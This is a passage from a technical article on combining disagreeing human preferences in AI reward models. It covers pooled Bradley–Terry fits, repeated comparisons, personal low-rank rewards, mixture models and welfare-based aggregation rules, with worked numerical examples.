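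Even with ideal sampling, covering all directions almost evenly would take many comparisons. If 3,000 feature differences with 768 entries each were drawn uniformly at random, random-matrix theory predicts that the best-covered direction would get about nine times as much coverage as the worst-covered one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove their theorem for perfectly uniform coverage and leave open how many comparisons would bring coverage close enough to uniform.

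Whether comparisons are uniform also depends on how the developer scales the features. If the second feature in the example were measured in units a tenth as large, the same two groups would have weights of (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0). Uniform comparisons on the new scale would give a different compromise, equivalent to (0.33, 0.66) on the old one, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Both compromises respect unanimity, but they resolve the disagreements differently. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether there is any meaningful standard for balancing the data in an embedding space.

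Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying PCA to the rescaled differences as a first check. With uniform data, each of 768 components would account for about 0.13 percent of the variance, so a few components with much larger shares would indicate an imbalance. The developer could then reweight the comparisons or collect pairs that differ along the neglected components. They have not tested this on a real dataset and leave open how to choose new pairs so that unanimity holds with as few comparisons as possible.

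## Can one set of weights represent people who disagree?

If comparisons cover every direction evenly, a pooled fit points along a kind of average of the annotators' own weights. With ordinary data, it can point the opposite way from their average. Suppose three people judge answers by length alone, each following a Bradley–Terry model, with weights of 4, −1.5 and −1.5. Their average weight is 0.33, so they value longer answers more on average.

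If they now compare two answers that differ by 1 in length, the first person picks the longer one with probability 0.98, and each of the others picks it with probability 0.18. The longer answer wins 45 percent of the comparisons, and the pooled fit gives length a weight of −0.20.

The sign changes because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. A weight of 4 is 2.7 times as large as a weight of 1.5, but it moves the probability only 1.5 times as far from ½. Two mild preferences therefore outweigh one strong one in the pooled share. *The Sign Estimator* describes this as a general fault of the standard method, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

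The size of the distortion depends on which answers people compare. Each row below assumes that the two answers in every comparison differ in length by the same amount.

| Difference in length | Share who pick the longer answer | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 44.9% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 36.5% | −0.28 |

Pooled comparisons generally can't determine the average reward. Halpern and colleagues note an exception when the link function is a straight line. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so comparisons between very similar answers can nearly recover the true average. But it would take about 16,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.8 percent from an even split with reasonable confidence. The method also assumes that the reward is linear and that the logistic curve holds for tiny differences.

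Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much this can reduce average benefit. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the log-odds of choosing one response over another are η times the difference in their rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues' account of the result, when η is large, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward can fall short of the best possible average benefit by a factor of about η or more. The Nash policy described earlier limits the factor to about η/2, and no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee better.

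### Asking the same person twice

An average also doesn't show how evenly people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. The first also has higher *Nash welfare*, which is the product of people's utilities instead of their sum.

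One comparison per person isn't enough to support such a rule, because a population split evenly between opposite preferences, such as weights θ and −θ, produces the same pooled data as one that is indifferent to everything. Halpern and colleagues credit *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) with showing this limit for Bradley–Terry choices.

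The simplest remedy is to ask the same person the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that lasting disagreement can be measured by taking the rate at which two people disagree about a pair and subtracting the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In the example with a difference of 1, two randomly drawn people disagree 49 percent of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 21 percent of the time. If everyone had the same preference and chose noisily, the two rates would be equal.

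Repeating a question doesn't identify annotators who see a tie but, forced to answer, pick at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that identifying them requires an option to abstain. The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so annotators who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. It also works on one pair at a time, and with 95 percent confidence and a margin of 0.1 on their scale, the guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated questions about a single pair, although 64 or fewer were enough in simulations with clearly separated cases.

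Learning how people disagree takes much less data with a linear reward, because different questions provide information about the same weights. For example, suppose half the people in one population have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), so they disagree about the first feature. In a second population, the weights are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so people disagree about the second feature. If everyone answers without error, nearly every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations. But if each person judges two pairs, with feature differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), everyone in the first population chooses the first response both times or neither time, while everyone in the second chooses it exactly once.

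Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version. With one comparison per person, a developer can recover the average weights:

average θ = (1/c)·average over directions q of Q(q)·q

Here Q(q) is the share of people who prefer the first response when the feature difference points along q, and c is a constant that depends only on the number of features. One comparison per person is not enough to recover the spread of the weights, but two per person determine their entire distribution. One comparison per person determines the averages of odd-degree products, such as θ₁ or θ₁²θ₂. It leaves the averages of even-degree products undetermined because people with weights θ and −θ give opposite answers, which cancel. An even-degree product such as θ₁θ₂ is the product of two odd-degree ones, so pairs of answers from the same person determine its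 average.

The theorem assumes that the developer can find a pair of responses for any direction in feature space, that the distribution of weights is continuous, and that every weight vector has length 1. The main results also assume error-free answers, though those for several comparisons per person extend to Bradley–Terry choices. The length assumption is a convention that the data can't confirm, because a person who never errs makes the same choices whether their weights are large or small. It is also why average weights can be recovered here, although average rewards generally can't be recovered from win rates alone. In the example with three people, it would change the weights to 1, −1 and −1, and their average from 0.33 to −0.33.

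Other kinds of question can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that a single answer about whether a preference is *strong* identifies the whole distribution for almost any fixed threshold of strength, if the developer can also control the length of the feature difference. Halpern and colleagues cite similar results for asking people to pick the best of three responses, and note that the time someone takes to answer can help indicate how strong their preference is. Most preference datasets lack the data these methods need. Even a second comparison helps only if the developer records that it came from the same person as the first.

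### Shared features with personal weights

If the data include annotator identities, a developer can fit a separate reward for each person. In the example with three people, a pooled model that always predicts that people will choose the shorter answer is right 55 percent of the time, while a model that uses each person's weight is right 87 percent of the time. No model could do better, because the remaining errors come from noise in the choices.

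Nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a network of their own. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, therefore share everything except the final weights:

r_h(c) = w_h·φ(c)

The network φ computes d features that are the same for everyone, and w_h contains person h's weight for each one. Training fits φ and the annotators' weights together. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_h to that person's choices, using the logistic regression described earlier.

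The same formula is called a low-rank reward. A table of rewards with one row per person and one column per response is the product of a matrix of personal weights and a matrix of features, so its rank is at most d. With 1,000 people, 10,000 responses and 32 features, 352,000 numbers determine all 10 million rewards. *LoRe* (2025), which Barreto and colleagues describe as proposing the same architecture, reports that its method adapted to new users better than its baselines and stayed effective as the number of users grew.

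Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated people, who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model wasn't given these properties and learned its own features from about 61,000 comparisons. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each new person, it predicted about 70 percent of that person's other choices. It beat the pooled model and also selected better responses in a best-of-N test with up to 40 candidates. Accuracy rose slightly with more comparisons per person, and the researchers consider 30 enough to adapt well.

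Part of the advantage over the pooled model comes from the design of the test. If people are equally likely to like or dislike each property, every simulated person has an equally common exact opposite, so no pooled model can average more than 50 percent accuracy. A model that learned its features from pooled data and then fitted personal weights to them is a more informative comparison, and it did no better than the pooled model without personal weights. A property that some people like and others dislike tends to cancel out in pooled training, which therefore does little to make the encoder represent it. Adding personal weights to an existing reward model may therefore achieve little, and the developer needs to distinguish annotators while the model is learning its features.

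Ten comparisons can't determine 32 weights, so the result depends partly on how the developer initialises, stops or penalises the fit. Larger personal models are harder to fit, and networks that gave each person a nonlinear reward did poorly with the same 10 comparisons.

A test closer to real preferences used 8 or 10 existing reward models in place of people. The researchers first removed the examples on which at most two of these reward models disagreed with the majority. The model being tested then learned from all but one of the reward models and adapted to the last one with 50 comparisons. In most cases it matched or clearly beat the pooled model. Each reward model had already averaged over the judgements of many people, so individuals may differ more than these reward models do. But the filter also increased disagreement, because it left an unusually contentious set of examples.

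Barreto and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among annotators. Their bound on the gap between training loss and population loss has a main term proportional to

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m)

where m is the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons from each. V_within is how much the loss varies for one person, and V_between is how much people's average losses differ. More comparisons per person shrink only the first part, so for a fixed total nm the bound is lowest with one comparison each. This seems to conflict with the need for two. But the bound describes how well the training loss represents the population, not whether the data reveal anybody's weights. A developer who wants personal rewards still needs several choices from each person, and the bound is a reason not to collect hundreds of them from a small group.

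### A few types, or a distribution for each response

Another option is to assume that people belong to a small number of types. If a share π_k of the population has reward r_k, the pooled preference probability is

P(a preferred to b) = Σ π_k·σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))

The developer doesn't know which type each annotator belongs to. The usual fitting method, *expectation–maximization*, uses each annotator's choices to compute the probability that they belong to each type. It then refits every type's reward to all the comparisons, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of this method that train a separate policy for each type without an explicit reward model.

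Once the types are known, a few comparisons can be enough to identify a new person's type. In the example, a third of people have a weight of 4 and the rest have −1.5. Someone who picks the longer answer once has a 73 percent chance of belonging to the first type. After three such choices, the chance is 99 percent. Learning the types is harder, because one comparison per annotator reveals only the pooled probabilities.

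Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of rewards whose combined votes match the observed share on each pair, without sorting annotators. Three rewards can reproduce cyclic majorities, which no single score can express. But more than one set may fit the same shares. If every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, half the population may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B the compromise. Or half may rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, which makes C the compromise. The pooled shares are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two populations apart.

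Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model for everybody but replace each response's score with a distribution of scores. In the version with normal distributions, response c has a mean μ(c) and a standard deviation s(c), and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. If all the standard deviations are equal, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The method needs no annotator identities and only one comparison per person. A large s(c) is meant to flag a response whose value depends on who is judging or on what instructions they had.

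The developer can then choose cautiously by scoring each response by a low percentile instead of its mean. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The second has the higher mean, but its 10th percentile is −1.36, compared with 0.36 for the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that scoring by a low percentile made a model trained on combined helpfulness and harmlessness data less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

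However, the formula doesn't remove the limit on what anonymous comparisons can reveal. When the means are equal, the probability is ½ for any standard deviations, so an even split on every pair fits wide distributions as well as narrow ones. The fitted spread depends on how win rates vary across pairs and on the assumption that scores are normal and independent. It is best treated as a warning that people disagree about something in a response, and it doesn't identify who is on each side.

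### One response for everyone

Personal rewards are enough when each person can get their own response. Halpern and colleagues list ways to serve several views at once, such as showing a range of answers, writing a consensus statement or sampling from a mixture of policies. They also warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs. Other cases allow only one result. The heart transplant researchers estimated separate weights for each participant, but a country has one allocation policy, so the developer needs a rule for combining people's preferences, which none of these models includes.

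An obvious rule is to maximize average benefit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a single policy should then follow the average reward across types of user, which requires information about the annotators beyond their pooled choices. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out the linear case. Their model chooses between two responses with feature difference z, and picks the first with probability σ(θ·z). Averaging over the pairs that users will face gives the model's *impact*:

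ψ(θ) = average of z·(σ(θ·z) − ½)

The benefit to person n, compared with a coin toss, is θ_n·ψ, where θ_n is that person's weight vector. Total benefit is therefore (Σ w_nθ_n)·ψ, where w_n is how much person n counts. The model that maximizes total benefit scores responses with the weighted average of people's weight vectors and always picks the response with the higher score.

The table applies this to the three people in the example, who count equally and face one pair that differs by 1 in length.

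| Rule | Chance of the longer answer | Benefit to the person with weight 4 | Benefit to each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights, higher score wins | 100% | 2 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Pooled fit, used as a probability | 45% | −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Pooled fit, higher score wins | 0% | −2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The second row illustrates another of their theorems. If users face the same kinds of pairs as annotators did, a pooled fit gives everyone the same expected benefit as drawing a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. This holds only if the model chooses according to its predicted probabilities. Best-of-N selection and training with a weak drift penalty exaggerate small differences in reward, which brings the result closer to the third row.

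An average of people's weights preserves every unanimous preference, on new responses as well as compared ones. In the six-candidate counterexample, the average is (0.33, 0.67), which ranks c′ above c without any special arrangement of the comparisons. This guarantee assumes that each person's estimated weights rank the pair correctly. It doesn't extend to majorities, and in the table the average weights rank a pair against the preference of two people out of three.

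A developer who finds that unacceptable can set a minimum benefit for each person. Because benefits are linear in ψ, this only adds linear constraints to the problem. If nobody in the example may fall below −0.3, the best policy gives the longer answer 70 percent of the time, and the three people's benefits are 0.8, −0.3 and −0.3. If nobody may do worse than they would under a coin toss, the only policy that meets the constraints is to give each answer half the time.

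Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators, with each response reduced to 15 features. The average-weights rule, the pooled fit and the rule of following a random person all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit prevented this, and the loss to everyone else came from protecting a small number of people. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences, and less in what they preferred. The researchers computed all the benefits from the same fitted weights that the rules use, so the results are the model's estimates and not measurements of people's satisfaction.

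The approach assumes that each person's preferences are linear in fixed features, that the developer knows which pairs users will face, and that good estimates of the individual weights already exist. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If one of the two people with a weight of −1.5 reported −2.6, the sum would turn negative and the shorter answer would win. The random-person rule avoids this because nobody can gain from misreporting. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

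Even honest answers may not show who cares more. Under Bradley–Terry, the length of a person's weight vector reflects how consistently they choose, so a careful annotator counts for more than a distracted one with the same values. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as Ge and colleagues do, removes that advantage along with any real difference in how strongly people care. Scaling can also change the outcome, as in the example, where the original weights favour the longer answer and the scaled weights favour the shorter one.
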